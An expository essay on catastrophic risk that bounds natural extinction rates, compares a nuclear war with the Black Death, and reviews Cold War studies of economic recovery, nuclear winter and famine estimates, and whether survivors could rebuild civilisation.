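Humanity's age puts a limit on the likely risk of extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that this risk has been constant at some yearly rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is *e* to the power −*μt*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it had been 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. If we count the two million years since the genus *Homo* emerged, the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

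They tested how much the selection effect could distort these figures. They supposed that a species must take some further step, such as inventing writing or science, before it can study its own past. If that step always took 200,000 years, every species able to study its past would have survived at least that long, so its long survival would be no evidence of safety.

If the step can come early by chance, the bias is small. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but species typically go extinct after a thousand. The few species that reach it must have done so unusually quickly, so their histories would typically be about a thousand years long. A history of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high risk. In the simplest model, where a single step is equally likely to happen in any year, the bias never raises the bounds by more than a factor of about two.

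Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed waiting time implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development could evidently have gone faster. They also checked the bounds against evidence that the selection effect is unlikely to distort. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years, and their highest estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Both are well within the bounds. Thomas objects that the correction was unnecessary, because humanity's reaching the stage of science is itself evidence of a low risk. This objection leaves the original bounds in place, so in practice both sides agree on them.

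The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined. David Manheim, whom Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, argued in 2018 that even natural pandemics may not qualify, because a disease that once would have wiped out a single isolated community could now spread around the world. He argued more broadly that estimates from the historical record ignore both selection bias and changes in the underlying risk, so the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the record suggests. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the point about travel but think the bounds still limit what a critic can claim. Anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied it at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times.

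Nobody faced a risk of nuclear war before 1945, so there is no earlier risk to multiply. Applying the same formula to the 81 years since then gives a very weak bound. The one-in-ten standard rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 1 in 35, and the one-in-a-million standard only those above about 1 in 6.

Even this bound combines the chance that a general nuclear war happens with the chance that humanity dies out if it does. Years of peace may be evidence that such wars are rare, but they are not evidence about what would follow one, because none has happened yet.

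Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare the natural risk of human extinction with the risk from nuclear war in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. They assume, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which makes the risk that year at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined. The comparison shows that having survived natural hazards for 200,000 years is no reassurance about nuclear weapons. Ćirković and colleagues, who count nuclear war among the risks to humanity's existence, likewise say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about man-made hazards.

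### Failures that people can see

Although no human could observe humanity's extinction, we can observe regions that failed to recover. Cahokia emptied and Egypt's farm output fell by half, but people elsewhere survived, and their descendants found the evidence. A modern archaeologist's existence never depended on Cahokia's survival, so the archaeologist can observe Cahokia from the outside, as Thomas's Martian observes Earth. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), lists other collapses, including those of ancient Sumeria, the Roman Empire, the Pueblo peoples and the Maya, and remarks that the damage often seems out of proportion to the outside disturbance.

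The historical record is better evidence about recovery than about extinction. Any record that people are alive to read will show that humanity has never died out, but it can still include societies that failed to recover, and ours does. A forecaster can include those failures in Laplace's rule. If three out of ten societies failed to recover, the rule gives a 4 in 12 chance that the next one will fail, compared with 1 in 12 if all ten had recovered.

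Selection still affects the regional record, though less strongly. Societies that collapsed often stopped writing, as Greece did after its palaces fell, and small societies may have left little for archaeologists to find. Historians therefore probably undercount failures, so the true rate of recovery may be lower than it appears.

We would also be less likely to find a lasting worldwide collapse in our past, even one that many people survived. If a catastrophe in 1350 had prevented every society from ever developing modern science, nobody today would be publishing statistics about recovery. Thomas's argument limits how much this matters, as it does for extinction, but we can't assume that the worldwide catastrophes in our past are a representative sample.

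Forecasters also cannot simply scale regional results up to the world. If ten regions each had a 1 in 3 chance of failing to recover, and their fates were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be 1 in 59,049. Their fates would not be independent in a nuclear war, which could strike many regions at once and deprive the others of trade and aid. West Germany and Japan recovered after the Second World War with help from undamaged countries.

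The strongest reason to expect humanity to survive is that people live in so many different environments, not that they have survived past catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all those environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

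### Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones

Another way to deal with a missing case is to study how the frequency of disasters falls as they get bigger, and to extend the pattern beyond the largest on record. Hanson does this with power laws. Under a power law, the chance of a disaster of severity greater than *s* in a given period is

P(S > *s*) = *ks*^−*α*

where *k* is a constant and *α*, the power, measures how quickly large disasters become rare. For deaths in terrorist attacks, Hanson takes *α* to be 1.4, so attacks above a threshold ten times as high are only about 4 per cent as common. For deaths in wars he takes 0.41, so wars above a threshold ten times as high are still 39 per cent as common.

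When *α* is below 1, disasters become rarer more slowly than their death tolls rise. If *α* is 0.41, wars that kill between 10 and 100 million people would cause nearly four times as many deaths in the long run as wars that kill between 1 and 10 million. Hanson infers that if this pattern holds for even the largest wars, most expected deaths from war come from those that would kill much of the world's population. On this view, humanity could have a long record of easily surviving wars and still face a serious risk from one it would not survive.

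The estimate of extinction risk depends on what happens at the top of the scale, where the death toll approaches the size of the population. Hanson compares two possibilities:

- If everyone is about equally vulnerable, the toll rises with the severity of the disaster until nobody is left. Extending the curve for wars in this way gives a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 that an event kills all of humanity.
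- If people differ greatly in their ability to survive, because of where they live, their health or their stores of food, each additional increase in severity kills a smaller number. A disaster just severe enough to kill everyone in the first case would kill half of humanity in this one. The yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is then less than 1 in 3 million.

These answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, although they use the same data on wars. As Hanson acknowledges, this is because no event on record has killed most of humanity, so anyone who extends the curve that far has to guess. If humanity needs at least a hundred survivors living near one another, as he assumes, the yearly risk in the second case rises to 1 in 500,000.

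Others have extended the same kind of curve and reached far more comforting results. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites its writer's earlier estimate that the yearly chance of a war causing extinction is "astronomically low". The writer fitted Pareto distributions (power laws) to the tail of yearly war deaths as a share of world population. That estimate and Hanson's both start from past wars and assume a similar mathematical form, so their disagreement is a reason not to trust either far beyond the data.

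Another reason for caution, Hanson notes, is that researchers dispute how widely power laws apply, and a different curve, the lognormal, may sometimes fit better. He also suspects that large disasters kill mostly through the social collapse that follows them. In his illustration of an event close to extinction, only one in fifty of those still alive after the initial disruption survives the collapse. He calls that part of the curve speculative.

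Nuclear weapons may have changed how often wars of different sizes happen. Hanson suggests that letting countries have them can discourage small wars while encouraging large ones. If so, wars fought before 1945 are a poor guide to how often the largest wars will now happen, and the fact that nuclear powers have rarely fought each other since then could mean either that such wars are unlikely or that the next one will be exceptionally large.

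Scientists can overcome the limits of the record for some natural hazards by studying them directly. Ćirković and colleagues point out that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more than counts of old craters, and that astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star from what they know of the sun's neighbourhood. The equivalent for nuclear war is to work out what the weapons would do to cities, the climate and the food supply.

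## How would a nuclear war differ from a plague?

English labourers' gains after the Black Death depended on land, tools and buildings that the disease had left intact. A nuclear war would destroy many of the buildings and tools. In 1985 Harwell and the other contributors to the SCOPE report on nuclear war considered the suggestion that the plague was its closest historical match. They rejected the comparison for six reasons:

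- The plague destroyed no buildings or roads, although some fell into disrepair.
- It did not attack crops or farm animals, so harvests shrank mainly because workers were scarce.
- Most survivors stayed healthy, though the experience affected their state of mind.
- Each survivor therefore had more equipment and natural resources to work with.
- Few places stayed contaminated for long.
- The deaths came over months or years, usually building up and tailing off gradually.

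Apart from the deaths and distress, they concluded, the plague's social effects had little in common with the likely effects of a nuclear war. Their list describes a large attack on cities well but an attack on military bases less well, and in two places it understates the plague's severity.

### Buildings, roads and machines

*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987) describes a typical Soviet warhead of the time, with a yield of 550 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. If it exploded in the air over a city, its blast would destroy most houses within 3.6 miles. On a clear day, its heat could ignite ordinary building materials at the same distance.

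Buildings farther away would still stand, but many would be hard to use. A medieval barn needed no power supply, whereas a modern factory needs electricity, fuel, water and parts from other factories. A 1978 earthquake in Sendai, Japan, killed only 27 people and left the rest of the country undamaged, yet Harwell reports that water and gas took more than a month to return. Nuclear weapons can also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can disable electronics and power systems beyond the reach of the blast.

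The plague could also ruin infrastructure, though more slowly. In Egypt, it left too few workers to maintain the canals. The survivors of a nuclear war would face the same shortage of workers in maintaining whatever the bombs had spared.

An attack on missile silos and military bases alone would do much less physical damage. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Senate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reviews government calculations for such an attack. Estimates of American deaths ranged from under 1 per cent to 11 per cent of the population, almost all from radioactive fallout. According to the study, the attack would at worst slightly impair the country's capacity for economic growth.

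The Office of Technology Assessment thought a nation might endure a limited nuclear attack, since the consequences would be on the scale of wars and epidemics that nations had endured before. This argument from past catastrophes is most plausible for a limited attack, because most of the physical capital would survive. Even so, as many as 20 million people could die, and the Office warned that no government could predict the results with any confidence.

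### Crops, animals and contaminated land

Fallout is the radioactive material that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion. How much it harms farming depends on the season. An attack in January might damage agriculture only indirectly, by destroying machinery or the fuel to run it. Fallout in spring could kill young plants, and fallout just before the harvest could make it too dangerous to bring the crop in. Nuclear winter, if it followed, could cut harvests even in countries that no weapon had hit.

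Losing animals would remove another source of recovery, as England's thirteenth-century sheep disease suggests. Modern farms also need fuel and industrial products, so a war could reduce their output even if it didn't damage their fields.

How long land stayed contaminated would depend largely on whether the weapons exploded in the air or on the ground. Weapons that burst high in the air produce almost no local fallout, and people could rebuild Hiroshima after such a burst. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that a 550-kiloton weapon exploding on the ground could spread a lethal dose of radiation over more than 1,000 square miles. The Office of Technology Assessment believed that workers could in principle decontaminate almost all areas within a few months of an attack on military bases, but that some regions might become almost uninhabitable after a larger attack.

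Governments might choose to accept contamination. *The Effects of Nuclear War* predicts that, to restart the economy, Soviet authorities would resume production early in contaminated areas and give people contaminated food rather than none.

The SCOPE list understates how long the plague remained a danger. It argues that few places stayed dangerous because the survivors were immune, but children born later had no immunity. Plague returned to England four times before 1400 and to Egypt far more often. Fallout weakens with time, so a single nuclear war might leave a less persistent threat to life than the plague did.

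### The survivors' health

Most people who lived through the plague could go back to work. After a large nuclear attack, millions of survivors would have burns, other injuries or radiation sickness, and many of the doctors who could have treated them would be dead. In Hiroshima, small cuts often turned into severe infections because radiation had lowered people's white blood cell counts.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* predicts that after a large American attack on the Soviet Union, mild radiation sickness, malnutrition and shock would weaken many people who could still work. Others would leave production to care for the sick, and factories short of parts would use labour in place of machines.

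Nuclear war and plague differ less in their long-term effects on health than many people assume. By 1985, researchers had found no statistically significant genetic effects in the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, though Harwell cautions that harm could appear in later generations. The Office of Technology Assessment expected millions of cancer deaths in the forty years after a large war, but in the attacked countries that number would be small compared with the immediate deaths. Illness would do the most economic harm in the first few years, when survivors would have to rebuild.

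### Speed

The plague took about five years to cross Europe and about two to pass through England, where the government kept issuing orders while people were dying. The disease could kill a large share of a town's inhabitants within months, so its slow spread mattered most for countries and regions. Some still had working governments and markets while others were at their worst.

A nuclear attack could strike a whole country within hours. For its largest attack scenario, the Office of Technology Assessment used government studies estimating that 35 to 77 per cent of Americans would die in the first thirty days. Neighbouring towns would need rescuers at the same time, and the Office thought it would make an enormous difference whether the president had survived.

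Further deaths would follow more slowly. The Office expected conditions to worsen before they improved, as survivors used up food and machines wore out, and thought this later damage could be as devastating as the explosions. It also noted that its analysis assumed the war would end. A few more weapons, aimed at the new centres of population and government, could stop a recovery that had just begun, much as the returning plague did in the fourteenth century.

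### Equipment and land for each survivor

A simple formula shows how output per person depends on how much equipment and land each survivor has:

*Y* = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

Here *Y* is total output, *K* is physical capital and land, and *L* is labour, each set to 1 before the disaster. The powers are illustrative and mean that a 1 per cent rise in *K* raises output by about 0.4 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in *L* by about 0.6 per cent. If the whole population works, output per person is *Y* divided by *L*, which equals (*K* / *L*)^0.4. It rises if a larger share of capital and land survives than of people, and falls if a smaller share does.

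If a plague kills 40 per cent of the people and leaves all the capital and land intact, output per person rises by 23 per cent, since (1 / 0.6)^0.4 is 1.23. Total output still falls by about a quarter, because there are fewer people to produce it.

If a war killed the same 40 per cent of the population and also destroyed 70 per cent of capital and land, output per person would be (0.3 / 0.6)^0.4, or 0.76, of its pre-war level, a fall of 24 per cent. If a quarter of the survivors were also too ill to work, the fall would be 36 per cent.

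The formula assumes that people can replace one input with another, for instance by digging with spades when the tractors have no fuel. If they cannot, the scarcer input limits output. With 60 per cent of the workers and 30 per cent of the capital and land, total output falls to 30 per cent of its old level and output per person halves.

Medieval survivors could often substitute in this way, for instance by raising sheep where they had too few ploughmen. Modern industry is less flexible, at least at first, because a refinery cannot run without its control equipment, however many people are willing to work there. The actual fall would probably lie between the two calculations, and much of the later argument about nuclear recovery is about which one it would be closer to.

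### What the Cold War studies found

Most Cold War studies predicted that the American economy would recover. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, counts more than thirty studies of the economic effects of nuclear war from the 1950s to the 1980s. The economist Lawrence Hill reviewed most of this work for the US government in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (1987). Hill found that researchers usually imagined an attack, subtracted the people and factories it would destroy, and put what remained into a model of the economy.

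At RAND in 1958, Paul Clark imagined the complete destruction of the fifty largest metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. He calculated that total output in the first year would be 56 per cent of its prewar level. After ten years it would be 89 per cent if the country kept investment constant and used new capital for consumer goods, and 128 per cent if it held consumption down for the first five years to build up capital.

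Other studies in Hill's review reached similar conclusions. Leonard Bickley and his co-workers concluded that if an attack killed 90 million Americans and destroyed 34 to 41 per cent of the capital stock, the survivors could live at the standard of the late 1950s. Bernard Sobin found that spending $295 million on a few key industries would let the economy support 200 million survivors instead of 151 million.

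Francis Dresch and Sanford Baum's 1973 simulations also found good prospects for recovery, but reviewers give different timetables. Hill says total output could return to its old level within a decade of the heavier attacks. Sastry and colleagues put full recovery within fifteen years, while Stoutland and colleagues cite a return to 80 per cent of the old level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack.

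Demographers also studied who would survive. In *The Postattack Population of the United States*, another RAND study, Ira Lowry (1966) simulated five attacks under varying assumptions about damage. In the fifteen resulting outcomes, between 2 and 62 per cent of the population died. He then examined the survivors' age, sex and race, and their later births and deaths. Only imbalances of age seemed to matter for population growth or recovery planning. This is reassuring about the mix of survivors, but it leaves open whether the economy could feed them.

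The formula helps explain the optimism. The table applies the formula to the losses assumed in three studies, using industrial capacity as a proxy for all capital and land.

| Assumed disaster | People surviving | Capital surviving | Output per person, with substitution | Without substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague (illustration above) | 60% | 100% | +23% | No change |
| Bear and Clark, 1960 | 60% | 44% | −12% | −27% |
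| Bull, 1973 | 56% | 34% | −18% | −38% |
| Sastry and colleagues, heaviest attack | 40% | 60% | +18% | No change |

When an attack kills people and destroys factories in roughly equal proportions, the calculation gives only a moderate fall in output per person. In the last row, calculated output per person rises even though three-fifths of the population has died. The formula treats the surviving capital as a single quantity, so it leaves out the effect of losing one industry that the others depend on.

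### Missing industries and the race against time

In 1965, J. Wright and B. Smith simulated attacks of 6,920 and 10,600 megatons, which left 82 and 68 per cent of American industrial capacity standing. When they required every industry to have all its peacetime inputs, usable capacity was zero in both cases. When they assumed that factories could do without some inputs, the country could use 78 per cent of the surviving capacity after the smaller attack and 63 per cent after the larger. The amount of surviving industry the country could use therefore depended on how well workers could improvise when inputs were missing.

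Sastry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model that the US government's emergency agency had commissioned to look for the smallest attack that would bring down the American economy. Their smallest attack targeted the fuel supply, destroying commercial ports and the plants that refined and stored liquid fuels. They found that 1 to 2 per cent of the Soviet arsenal could cause a collapse lasting decades, in which most Americans might starve within months and survivors might live at "near-medieval levels of existence".

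The Office of Technology Assessment had studied a smaller attack on fuel supplies, in which ten Soviet missiles, each with ten warheads, struck oil refineries. It calculated that the attack would destroy 64 per cent of refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. It expected immense economic damage but thought recovery possible. The two studies examined different attacks, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but the gap between their conclusions is large and depends partly on how well people could manage without fuel.

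Some engineers were hopeful about fuel supplies. Hill describes a 1980 proposal for a makeshift unit that would turn crude oil into diesel, which would get fuel to survivors much sooner. Edward Pearsall, who designed hypothetical attacks to create shortages, believed that alternative suppliers, substitute materials and more manual labour could overcome them. Sastry and colleagues warn that their results are only suggestive and that their model is better at showing trends than exact levels of output. They left out fallout and the electromagnetic pulse, both of which would make matters worse.

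Survivors would also have to improvise quickly. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, worked out the condition for success. Sidney Winter, an economist at RAND, called an economy viable if it could feed its workers, replace worn-out capital and meet the government's essential needs from its own production. As Hill sets out the model, an economy is on the edge of viability when

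output = *cL* + *dK* + *R*

where *c* is what each worker needs to live on, *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year, and *R* is the government's fixed claim. An economy with too little capital to meet these claims can still recover if it has enough food in store to keep people alive while they rebuild. Winter called this a race between rebuilding the capital stock and running out of supplies.

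In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the people and 30 per cent of the capital and land are left. Suppose each survivor needs half the pre-war output per person, which takes 30 per cent of total pre-war output. Suppose also that replacing the tenth of the capital that wears out each year takes 3 per cent, and the government needs 5 per cent. Together these needs come to 38 per cent of pre-war output. If people can substitute one input for another, output is about 45.5 per cent of its pre-war level, which leaves something for rebuilding. If they cannot, output is only 30 per cent, and the survivors need all of it. They would have to live partly on stocks while raising capital from 30 to about 39 per cent of its old level. If the stocks ran out first, output would shrink further.

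In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office of Technology Assessment also described a race between restoring production and running out of stocks. In its largest case, an attack with much of the Soviet arsenal, it expected most stocks to last for a time because there would be fewer survivors. It thought even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But if stocks ran out before production recovered, the United States might return to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". The Office declined to predict whether production would recover in time.

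### Assuming that society still works

Neither Winter's equation nor the formula for output includes money, law or government. Hill's main criticism of the recovery studies is that most economic models take these for granted. They assume that people trust the currency, courts enforce property rights, firms can sell for a profit and workers have reason to turn up. The models therefore assume that social order holds, which is part of what the argument from past catastrophes is meant to show.

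*The Effects of Nuclear War* explains why that assumption is doubtful. People may refuse to leave home for work if they expect looters, and roads may be too dangerous for trade. Barter is inefficient, and paying workers in ration cards requires a stronger government than the survivors would probably have. Owners might hide stocks for fear that the authorities would seize them, and nobody might know who owned a damaged factory. Hirshleifer foresaw most of these troubles in 1955, though he expected government to survive them.

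England's king, council and courts survived the Black Death, but in a nuclear war an enemy might aim at all three. The plague therefore doesn't show whether people could restore a government after losing its capital city and most of its officials.

Later modellers tried to include institutions and behaviour. In 1979, Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner found that surviving factories would not be enough for recovery without active management by the authorities. David Peterson and his co-workers added people's psychological responses and found a level of damage beyond which those responses prevented recovery. Sastry and colleagues, who used a revised version of Peterson's model, argue that the earlier models were bound to mislead because they showed steady peacetime growth resuming almost as soon as the attack was over.

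The newer models are more realistic about what could go wrong, but no one has data on how Americans would behave after losing half the population. Modellers have to guess the size of the psychological effect, just as earlier modellers guessed that there would be none, so neither group has found the true rate of recovery. Still, the pessimistic models show that the optimistic results depended on assumptions, and that a country could fail to recover economically even with many of its factories intact.

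Stoutland and colleagues present Hill's review as the strongest Cold War case for optimism and say Hill concluded that recovery could take just a few years. Hill is more guarded in the review's summary, describing the calculations as "merely suggestive of recovery potential" if institutions do not get in the way, and calling for research on whether they would. Stoutland and colleagues also report that a New York Times article on the 1987 study quoted a less cautious Defense Department official, who believed the country could recover from all-out war in two to four years because "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it".

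### Today's economy

The world economy has changed greatly since these studies. Stoutland and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of international trade now involves supply chains that cross several countries, and many firms hold few spare parts because they order only as needed. Banks and payment systems depend on data centres, telecommunications and electricity. Many of the largest financial centres, including New York, London and Shanghai, are in nuclear-armed countries.

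A nuclear war could harm countries that took no part in it. New Zealand is far from any likely target, but a 2024 study for the Toda Peace Institute concluded that losing trade, finance, energy and digital services would severely test the country. Stoutland and colleagues cite a US commission that warned in 2008 that an electromagnetic pulse or an attack on critical infrastructure could nearly halt the American economy. People might have to pay in cash, or barter if recovery was slow.

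These warnings point to weaknesses but don't estimate how much output would fall. No one has made a comprehensive new estimate since the Cold War, and existing global models are poorly suited to making one. Harwell explained in 1985 that such models described slow trends and had failed to reproduce even past links between climate and food. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) similarly concludes that researchers lack the data, understanding and models to link a particular war to particular effects on society.

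The National Academies also point out that connections can help. A country with many trading partners can replace a lost supplier, and aid can travel quickly along trade routes. Medieval Europe had far weaker connections, which limited how much distant disasters could harm it and how much outside help it could get. Whether modern trade would do more harm or good after a nuclear war depends on how many countries could still trade.

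### What medieval Europe lacked

Optimists can reply that the SCOPE list includes only advantages that plague survivors had. People today have knowledge, medicine and trading partners that fourteenth-century Europeans lacked.

Survivors of a nuclear war would have the advantage of modern knowledge. No one in 1348 knew what caused plague, whereas modern survivors would know why they had to boil water and how to make fertiliser. The most developed countries also recovered best from twentieth-century wars. But a large attack would do the most damage in cities, where many engineers, scientists and doctors live. *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that rural survivors might be hardier, but they would lack some key industrial skills.

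Some of the knowledge is also built into machines that are easy to disable. Hill describes a 1975 study of industrial plant controls, which found that manufacturers were replacing air-driven instruments with electronic ones much more vulnerable to nuclear attack. Important components came largely from two regions of the country. Industry now depends far more on electronics, so this advantage may be smaller than it appears.

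Antibiotics can now cure plague and many other infections. But *The Effects of Nuclear War* identifies medicines as the one essential product that would probably be in desperately short supply from the start, because they spoil quickly and are made only in cities. Doctors' knowledge of hygiene and wound care would still save many lives, but they would have few drugs and far more patients than they could treat.

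The optimists' best reply is that some countries would be undamaged. Hill thought that many economies would escape direct attack, and that the largest gap in the recovery studies was their failure to consider these economies. Imports from them could relieve the shortages that the models found. A single tanker of fuel or shipment of spare parts might restart an industry when no domestic substitute could. With enough such help, a country might recover much as West Germany did after 1945.

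Medieval Europe may also have had less damaged regions to help it recover, since pollen evidence suggests that the plague spared much of Poland and the Baltic. Modern ships could bring help faster and from farther away, but Hill warns that foreign governments might be unwilling to trade, transport might break down and the dollar might lose its value. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the outside world could be a source of help or further danger. Even willing partners could send little food if nuclear winter had ruined their own harvests.

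## Could people rebuild after losses larger than any on record?

By most estimates, the explosions in a nuclear war would kill a smaller share of humanity than the Black Death did. Hunger could kill a far larger share if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests around the world. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do that, so estimates of total deaths range from tens of millions to more than five billion.

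### Warheads and deaths

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Their armed forces held 9,745 of these for possible use and had deployed 4,012, more than 2,000 of them on missiles at high alert. The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the total. The world's stock has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s and is still falling because the two countries are dismantling retired weapons. But the number held for possible use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

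William MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. Its *End Notes* cite studies in which the American death toll from a Russian attack runs from tens of millions to hundreds of millions, according to what the warheads hit. They also cite Luisa Rodriguez's 2019 estimate that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people directly. That is about 0.6 per cent of the people alive today, a smaller share of the world's population than the Second World War killed.

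Estimates that include famine are far higher. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, as *Extinction of the human species* reports. They modelled six wars that put 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, three of which are in the table. The famine column counts people without enough food to survive by the end of the second year, out of the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion.

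| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine | Famine, share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, Russia and allies | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The largest war would directly kill 360 million people, about 5 per cent of humanity and half the Black Death's share. Famine after the same war would kill about four-fifths of humanity, eight times the plague's share. The nearest precedent for a loss that large on a continental scale is the decline of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, which took more than a century.

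### From burning cities to lost harvests

The heat and blast of a nuclear explosion would start fires across a city. With enough fuel and the right weather, these can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. There it absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher, while the ground below grows darker, colder and drier.

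Part of this process has happened after forest fires. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun heated it and travelled around the world for months. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table. Forest fires are also weak evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce.

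In Xia and colleagues' model, soot affects the climate for about a decade, most severely in the first few years. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the main crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger fall than any since worldwide records began in 1961. The loss reaches about half with 47 million tonnes, and around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes. Northern countries lose the most, while Australia can still grow enough wheat to feed its people.

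The death tolls also depend on what governments do with the remaining food. The figures in the table assume that countries stop trading food, that each feeds as many of its own people as it can on about 1,900 calories a day, and that people eat half of the grain that livestock would have eaten. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none at home and fed all the grain to people, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest war between India and Pakistan. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths from that war is therefore partly a prediction about politics, and a reasonable one, since bad distribution also contributed more to the Bengal famine of 1943 than the size of the harvest did. After a war between the United States and Russia, no way of sharing the food would save everyone.

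The soot would also damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The deaths would continue for a century, because extra exposure raises a person's risk for life. This harm is serious, but it is tiny compared with the possible famine and would do little to prevent rebuilding.

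### The dispute over soot

Critics of these forecasts mostly doubt the early steps, the estimates of how much of a city would burn and how high the soot would rise. Earlier studies assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person in rich countries, with the same mix of materials everywhere. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption for the United States with a map of everything that could burn, in squares 250 metres wide, including timber, roofing, furniture, cars, petrol stations and refineries. Alan Robock and Owen Toon, who co-wrote it, have led much of the research on nuclear winter. The map should improve future estimates, but it doesn't show how much of the fuel would burn.

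In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional nuclear war and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than earlier studies had predicted. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) argues that for forty years researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while researchers at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike would be suicidal because the attacker would suffer the cooling too. Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory replied that too much was uncertain to know how the climate would change.

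Ross clearly sides with the universities and thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike credible. That interest may explain why the laboratories study some questions and not others, but it is not evidence of how high soot rises. Ross also accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee reported in 2025. It ran no models of its own, and its assignment did not include radioactive fallout. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and in how people would respond. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. Nobody knows how well rubble burns, or how much soot rain would wash out before it reached the stratosphere. By Ross's reading, the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool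 the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much would rise so high.

The committee also thought many earlier scenarios were too big. It proposed a war with 2,000 warheads as the largest case for future models, and thought countries were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. The 4,400 warheads in the table are more than twice that number, and more than the nine nuclear-armed countries together have deployed today. The committee called for scientists to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as other climate scientists already do. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

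A toll of five billion deaths therefore depends on severe assumptions at several steps, but nobody can rule it out until scientists understand city fires better. Optimists about rebuilding have to show that people could recover from losses that large, and some have tried.

### Would enough people survive?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether each would kill off the survivors within about a generation:

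- Half of humanity dies, with no damage to infrastructure or climate. She thinks extinction exceedingly unlikely.
- Ninety per cent die, and there is widespread destruction and a nuclear winter. About 800 million people survive the initial catastrophe, and she thinks extinction very unlikely.
- A worse war that includes biological weapons kills 99.99 per cent. About 800,000 people survive, and she thinks extinction fairly unlikely.

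Her argument begins with the grace period, a term used by Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch. For a year or more after the catastrophe, survivors could live on leftover food and goods while they learned to feed themselves. Some would already know how, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. In a nuclear winter, people might have to spend up to a decade fishing or growing food by methods that need little warmth.

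Rodriguez takes seriously the evidence that untrained people die quickly in unfamiliar places. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, a British voyage of the 1840s, died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. The men were fit and well supplied but did not know how to hunt there. This is a strong reason to expect many deaths among city people, but a weaker reason to expect them among farmers who stay where they already know how to live.

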